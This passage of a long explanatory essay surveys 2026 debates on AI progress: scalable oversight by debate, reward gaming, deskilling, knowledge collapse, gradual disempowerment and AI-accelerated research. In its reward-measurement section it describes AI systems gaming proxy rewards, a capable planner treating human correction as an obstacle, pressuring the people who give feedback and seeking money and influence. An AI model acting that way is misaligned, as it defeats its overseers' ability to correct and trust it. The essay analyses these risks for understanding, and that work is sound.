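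Debate seems to help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong more than two times in five. The study also reports a rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent on related topics, but by its own test that rise was not statistically significant.

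Debate may work less well as the gap in ability between an AI and its supervisor grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of oversight in four settings, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four settings as the supervised system became stronger. Earlier work found that larger models are better critics, but their answers are also harder to criticise. Whether a person with an AI critic can keep up depends on which of these effects grows faster.

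The best method may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest AI judges did 6.3 per cent better than with debate, while two stronger ones did about 3 per cent worse. The result comes from a single pair of advising models, so it is only suggestive.

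Developers can also reward each step of a solution, or have models help evaluate other models, with humans making the final judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for step-by-step checking comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a single step often has a checkable answer. It concludes that there is too little evidence to rank these methods for AI agents doing open-ended work.

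### Where checking is no easier than finding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which is the best reply to the worry about how people could judge work better than their own. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if it took an expert an hour to solve. In November 2026, proof checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody fully understood it.

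But someone must first define "correct" exactly, and the check must finish before people act on the result. For example, an engineer can quickly test whether a bridge holds a lorry, but not whether it will stand for a century.

Research into AI safety has the same difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is deceptive. Most proposals for supervising such work split it into smaller questions, but experts may disagree about those too. Errors also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent judgements, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 36 per cent of the time. Splitting a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of this research.

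People can misread evidence that is true. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 per cent of people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that 10 per cent die. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can therefore mislead a judge even when neither side says anything false.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for such human errors by adding the rate at which a check passes a false claim to the rate at which the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 10 and 5 per cent, at most 15 per cent of false claims survive one round of checking. Three independent rounds would cut that limit to about 0.3 per cent, but extra rounds don't help if the same misunderstanding spoils every one.

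### When the measure replaces the goal

Grounded rewards avoid some of these problems, but somebody still has to turn the outcome into a number, and a system can raise that number without achieving its purpose. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem, notes that if Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant were rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Something similar has happened in a video game, where an AI system learned to collect points by driving a burning boat in circles instead of finishing the race.

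Greater knowledge can make this worse. Suppose 999 ways to raise the step count involve walking and one uses the paint shaker. A system that knows only ten of these 1,000 ways will almost certainly recommend a walk, but one that knows them all will choose the shaker because it gives the highest count. A rough measure that works well for a weak system may therefore fail when the system is stronger.

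Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems that pursue goals over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that stop thinking in human ways may be harder to interpret. Their main safeguard is to keep correcting the reward. For example, if a system told to make paperclips began to cause distress, people's reactions would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for one another, but admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

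Byrnes agrees that correction by trial and error works now and expects it to keep working for quite a while. He thinks it will eventually fail because a system that plans well enough will treat correction as an obstacle to its goal and plan around it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Correcting the reward after the first serious failure also won't help if that failure is irreversible. He doesn't think adding human feedback to the reward solves the problem either, because a system could raise its score by pressuring the person who gives the feedback.

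An AI with a badly chosen goal could affect many people besides its user, because money and influence help with almost any long-term aim. Even a system given five years to teach one person Spanish could use extra money to hire tutors or fund research into teaching. For this to end in catastrophe, a system would have to plan far ahead, be able to act on its plans, and care about people only as a means to its goal.

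Byrnes thinks this indifference is the default for systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. He is less worried about the language models of 2025, which get most of their habits from human text. His examples show that the danger is real, but they don't justify his near-certainty that every reinforcement learner would be indifferent without a new technique. People learn from rewards too, and a commenter on Byrnes's post noted that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that merely made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes replies that people have inborn social drives, such as the wish to be admired, and that nobody yet knows how to write these into a program.

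Another commenter suggests that developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because a system that cheats on its tasks won't become extremely capable. That is a good reason to expect developers to stop obvious cheating, and Byrnes agrees that they will. But a fix that works in every case they test can still fail in a more extreme one.

Sutton asked in a talk whether the threat is a property of these AI systems, which don't exist yet, or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that Sutton readily predicts what future systems will be able to do, so he can't dismiss predictions about their motives just because the systems don't exist yet.

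### From knowledge to power

Some knowledge would be dangerous even if training went perfectly. *Alignment is a Tightrope Walk* (futurisold, 2025) quotes Michael Nielsen's remark that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that it can be used to help or to harm. If HAWK had been in use when Claude found its weakness, someone could have kept the discovery secret and exploited it. The danger is the same whether an AI system, a company or a government holds the secret.

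However, acting on a discovery usually takes materials, money and the cooperation of other people. Physicists knew by 1939 that splitting uranium atoms releases enormous energy, but the United States needed six more years and over 100,000 workers to build a bomb. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

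This is a strong reply to the idea that a system could take control of the world just by thinking. It is weaker for software, where knowing about a flaw may be most of what an attacker needs, and for governments and large companies, which already have the resources. An AI system also may not need to seize resources, because people may hand them over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies to let AI make decisions about investment and suppliers, because companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower.

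The remaining premise is that people can use a discovery to do harm faster than others can defend against it. The people at risk can often use the same discovery to protect themselves, as HAWK's designers did when they withdrew it. Defenders have the advantage if a repair takes days, as it can in software, but attackers have it if the repair takes years.

### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

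People may also become worse at tasks they hand over to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres then did examinations with or without the AI, depending on the date.

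The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

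The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because endoscopists weren't randomly assigned to work with or without it. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload may explain the result. Even with the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it, which would also be expected if the patients or working conditions had changed.

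In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the AI is taken away. They recorded how often 13 endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
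| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced endoscopists using AI was statistically significant. Neither group showed a lasting gain or loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so any harm might fade once they stop using it. But some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

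AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later performed better, though it studied only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little evidence that AI makes doctors worse, but most studies have followed them for months or a few years, and none has yet followed doctors who worked with AI for their whole careers.

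Losing a skill is dangerous only if people will need it again. Few people can light a fire without matches, and it rarely matters. Losing skills to AI would matter if AI systems failed when nobody could do the work without them, or if people lost the knowledge they need to judge what AI produces.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how a society might lose knowledge. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one patient. Each is more useful with the other. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about that patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI supplies the diagnosis, she has less reason to make that effort, and everyone else loses what she would have contributed.

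Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is this year's stock of general knowledge and G′ is next year's. δ is the share that goes out of date or is forgotten each year, e is the effort people put into learning, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. Suppose the stock is 80, a tenth of it is lost each year, and people's efforts add 8, so it stays at 80. If AI leads people to halve their effort, they add only 4 a year, and the stock falls towards 40. But studying a case is less rewarding for someone with little general knowledge, so people may cut their effort again, and the stock would then keep falling.

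In the full model, human general knowledge can eventually vanish, even though each person gets excellent advice until then. This happens only if AI is accurate enough and people respond by putting much less effort into learning. It doesn't happen if curiosity or professional duty keeps them learning. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how strongly people respond, so the model shows that the danger is possible but not that it is likely.

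They also criticise the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. AI's discoveries in 2026 make that assumption look doubtful, at least in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues did examine a version in which AI generates some new knowledge. In that version, some general knowledge survives, but it can still collapse to a low level unless AI can fully replace human learning. Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that their model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. Real societies include older people who pass on what they know and enthusiasts who study a subject whether or not it is useful to them.

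The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. Programmers may have stopped working out some problems or moved the same reasoning into private chats. Either way, they left fewer answers for others to find.

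The model implies that less accurate AI could leave society better off. A summary by the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, but patients are unlikely to accept a deliberately worse diagnosis. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn also raise welfare, without making AI less accurate. In a related model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's collective learning worse on at least one subject, which suggests keeping the specialised systems.

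### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in AI ability. Governments and markets serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. A government that taxes wages needs its citizens to be healthy and productive, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, this dependence disappears, and institutions have less reason to provide what people want.

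Replacing people with AI could reinforce itself. A student who expects AI to translate contracts in five years has little reason to learn how, and an employer has little reason to teach her. The resulting shortage of translators makes AI more attractive. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People might stay rich for a long time while their share of economic power shrank, as Restrepo's model of wages also allows. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

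This argument holds only if AI becomes more competitive than people in nearly every role and people fail to protect their influence by other means. Evidence on the second condition from countries that rely on oil revenue is mixed. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work, and many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens economically, though even oil states still need people as officials and soldiers.

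Jedlička mainly objects that the account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, it treats people as bystanders to change driven by technology, whereas societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that noticing the problem may not be enough because the companies and states that gain from AI will also gain the means to weaken resistance.

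That reply explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere. Different countries may adopt AI at different speeds, and one country's bad experience could warn the others. Jedlička still doesn't conclude that the future will be peaceful, because he expects that people's fear of losing their place could itself cause a social upheaval, possibly before AI is capable enough to replace them.

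## Why do informed people still disagree?

People can agree on the established facts about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still expect very different things from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, saw the proof as cause for alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it amazing but thought many people had misunderstood it.

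### Two readings of one proof

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that people could once suspect that AI solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed that doubt, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Nobody could build a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same process might soon produce material that would work.

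A milestone is better evidence if people name it beforehand than if they pick it afterwards, but not everyone who named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis meant it as a warning sign. Williams points out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI system that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. That story is about a badly chosen goal, and it doesn't imply that a system able to prove the hypothesis must be dangerous.

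In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that AI couldn't have done it alone. He also argues that mathematics has tools unlike any in biology, business or robotics. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose more than two million lines took people years to write. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which amazed people but didn't lead to much outside chess.

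The point about guidance may hold for this proof, but it doesn't hold for research mathematics in general. The news round-up *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's report that most of the 377 results it counted in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. The Deep Blue comparison is also weak, because IBM built that machine only to play chess, while people use Claude for many kinds of work.

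Marcus's point about checking is stronger, and Yudkowsky could accept most of it because his prediction covers only what people can test. They disagree about how far success will carry over from fields with reliable checks to fields without them, and about whether AI research is one of the checkable fields.

### Does skill carry over to work that nobody can check?

Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that AI succeeded at mathematics first because mathematicians can explain exactly what they do. He writes, "The machine needs only a description." AI companies have also paid mathematicians to record their reasoning, which gave the models more to learn from. But much of a plumber's skill is hard to put into words. If Alberto is right, AI's success in mathematics is little evidence that it can learn plumbing, unless training on problems with checkable answers also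 teaches it more general skills.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Where and What to Reward*. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, either competition mathematics problems or ordinary chatbot requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a second model that predicted which replies people would prefer. The conversation score is how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to one from an early version of GPT-4.

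| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, predicted preferences | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, predicted preferences | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Practising mathematics made one model much better at programming, although the problems contained almost no code. On one conversation test, it also produced about 71 per cent of the improvement that practising conversation did, but on a second test it produced only 45 per cent. Practising on more questions with checkable answers didn't seem to close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored only 65.0 per cent in conversation.

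The conversation tests measure whether a reply pleases a judge, not whether it is wise or true. The model had also never learned to act as an assistant, so almost any practice at answering questions might have helped. The study shows that some skill transfers, but not that a system trained on proofs would become good at, say, running a hospital.

Transfer can also do harm. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The larger model did improve on a puzzle called BoxNet, where the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

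Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies that training favours. For example, a model that learns from mathematics to turn every problem into an equation may do better in physics but worse on a timetable, where trying out arrangements would work better. On 240 questions, the number of different strategies the larger model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

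Skills seem to transfer to mathematics more easily than from it. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its skill at logic and puzzles came mainly from training on them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports limited gains outside mathematics for models trained on mathematics alone.

Evidence from larger commercial models is less controlled. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so this kind of training can raise a broad score without better pretraining. But such scores come mostly from tests with answers that someone can mark. When Epoch tested models on its own office work, where quality is partly a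 matter of judgement, no model met the employee standard on any task.

Human ratings only partly fill this gap. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that non-experts can't certify expert writing. For now, the evidence supports Marcus's view of how unevenly skill spreads, but it doesn't support the idea that mathematical training is useless outside mathematics.

### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

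Weak transfer from tasks with checkable answers to other tasks might not matter for long if AI could find better ways to train AI, since some of these might work without automatic checking. A program can check parts of AI research, such as whether a change to training lowers the loss, but not whether a research direction is worth two years of work.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no clear bottleneck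 ahead. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more researchers would have to get done, with AI's help, to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, researchers' output must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out first, which raises the requirement,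 so Cotra suggests about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to agree with her estimate, but such reports are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers who worked more slowly with AI believed it had made them faster.

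Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credited AI with too much. He argues that if AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses,

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Researchers would need about 3.5 times the labour to double progress with the same computing power, but only twice the labour if computing power also doubled. Allowing for the computing power Anthropic added cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to under half. The exact share depends on how much was added, but even on Tadepalli's account AI's contribution is large.

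Reinforcement learning, rather than research done by AI, may also explain why models began to improve faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. This would explain a single jump in speed, but if the pace keeps rising, AI's own contribution becomes a more likely cause.

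Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The findings appeared in the safety report for a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company credited that model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

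The 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how much faster the researchers work. Suppose steering each of those changes takes a quarter of the time that writing it used to take, and the other 12 per cent take no human time. Coding would then take 22 per cent as long as before. But if coding was only a third of the researchers' work, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, making them only about 1.35 times as fast.

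In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been describing a change since October, or using the term for any help AI gives its developers. His statement is evidence that AI helps Google DeepMind, but doesn't establish that progress there is accelerating.

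OpenAI's models have recently begun improving faster, but this does not settle whether AI will surpass human knowledge. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss, a measure of prediction error, of 13 OpenAI models on company code kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

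A fast fall in the loss may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of human research at once. The steep section of the graph would then reflect a company catching up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

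Loss also isn't the same as ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss data on 4 December and noted that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Two capability indices show no matching break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use long answers.

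Even if AI speeds up AI research, an intelligence explosion need not follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three steps. Better models do more research work, more work leads to more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but still thinks an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

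In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that the loop can sustain itself at all and compares it to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the parts of a cell, but they can't get the parts to keep one another going. He thinks AI systems that improve pieces of their own software under human direction are in a similar position. This is a fair objection to claims that AI already improves itself without people, but it doesn't count against METR's finding, which concerns AI and people working together.

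### How the main positions have fared

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also thought AI could overtake people as it did in chess on only a few real tasks, because people already perform close to the best possible level on most of them. Evidence on jobs by August 2026 showed no widespread displacement, which fits the first prediction. Their related prediction, that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people at forecasting, has held so far because the best teams are tied. But mathematics now looks like a large exception to their claim that AI could overtake people on only a few tasks. This only partly weakens their main argument, because even a superhuman discovery can take decades to change ordinary life.

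Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared language models to writing, print and markets in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). In their view, a model is a new way for people to use what other people know, not a mind that might overtake them. Gopnik and two colleagues had earlier tested the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering something. They asked children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Children and adults were more likely than the models to choose the teapot, which has a round base, over the ruler, which people usually associate with a compass.

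Gopnik's view still describes much of what happens when someone asks a chatbot about tax law, but it fits the 2026 discoveries less well. Claude relied heavily on what people had written to find a new inequality, but a library would not have found it. The systems that made these discoveries also tried ideas and checked the results, which a model that only predicts text does not do. Gopnik could therefore be right about what imitation lacks, even if her account no longer describes the most capable systems.

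Those who expect superintelligence soon have made some of the most specific predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent around the end of that year. Late in 2025, members of the team said they expected the crucial steps to take longer. Mowshowitz now estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. The early steps have therefore gone roughly as the scenario described, but the decisive ones have not happened yet.

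Some people who follow AI closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Marcus can claim a better record on a different question, since he says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would produce proofs, conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible, partly because it would discourage young mathematicians. It already looks reasonable for proofs but remains untested for definitions. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's new model wasn't posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches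 of mathematics.

Klainerman also asks what score a machine could have improved to discover algebra or the theory of evolution. No existing score directly measures the value of a concept. But a new concept can help prove theorems that were out of reach before, so a system rewarded for proving hard theorems might invent one for that purpose. This would be difficult if the concept became useful only after decades, as the best ones sometimes do.

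### What forecasts and surveys show

Forecasts of the Riemann proof were badly wrong. On Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as recently as July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Williams reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. Claude gave the Riemann proof a 0.05 per cent chance within a 40-day period and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

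Opinion can also overcorrect. Within about a week, a prediction market's estimated probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz called the new estimate an overreaction, though he thought the old one had been too low.

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others were asked a similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Occupations are made up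 of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

In a 2025 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Many of them may have been right about the methods of the time. But the phrase doesn't specify whether new forms of reinforcement learning count as current approaches. The survey also came before the discoveries of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

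Recent public surveys mostly measure worry, not expectations about what AI will be able to do. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll of US adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Respondents could have either concern because they expect superintelligence or because they expect people to misuse much weaker systems.

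### Who has a stake in the answer?

Many of the people with the best evidence also benefit if others believe them. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. The company presents this as a safety matter, but it also suggests to investors that Anthropic is ahead. Alpöge, the main witness to Claude's part in the Riemann proof, also works at Anthropic.

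Critics have interests as well. Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need help from symbolic software such as Lean, so a proof that relied on Lean suits his position. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about the outcome he now thinks is close. Klainerman belongs to a profession whose standing is at risk, and newsletter writers earn subscriptions by expressing strong views.

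These interests are a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. Statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Brown's account of what OpenAI's model couldn't do, deserve extra weight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the loss data gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

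### Disagreements about knowledge and values

Some disputes would continue even if everyone accepted the same facts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember November 2026 as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Klainerman had argued a month earlier that proving theorems isn't the main purpose of mathematics. His example is the equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve it, but Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

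Yates is talking about what AI can do, and Klainerman about what people come to understand. They could agree on every detail of the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether AI had surpassed human knowledge. A new measurement wouldn't settle this, but specifying which kind of knowledge each side means would help.

Alberto goes further and argues that a discovery's value depends on the people who receive it. Instructions for a hydrogen bomb hidden among Julius Caesar's papers, he says, would have changed nothing, because nobody in Rome could have used them. But the example works only because Caesar had no machine that could follow the instructions for him. A drug that no doctor understands can still help a patient recover, so a discovery can be valuable without human understanding if a person or machine can use it.

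People also value different things. Alberto reports that many mathematicians are grieving because looking for new mathematics gave their lives meaning, and he thinks others shouldn't mock their grief. He quotes the blogger Noah Smith, who says that people who took pride in solving hard problems will have to find other sources of accomplishment. Nearly everyone would accept that loss in exchange for a cure for a disease, but the case is less clear for a theorem with no practical use, which mathematicians might have enjoyed trying to prove for another century.

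People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Two people might both think such self-improvement has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, yet one may want companies to stop immediately, while the other, whose child has an incurable illness, may want them to hurry in the hope of a cure.
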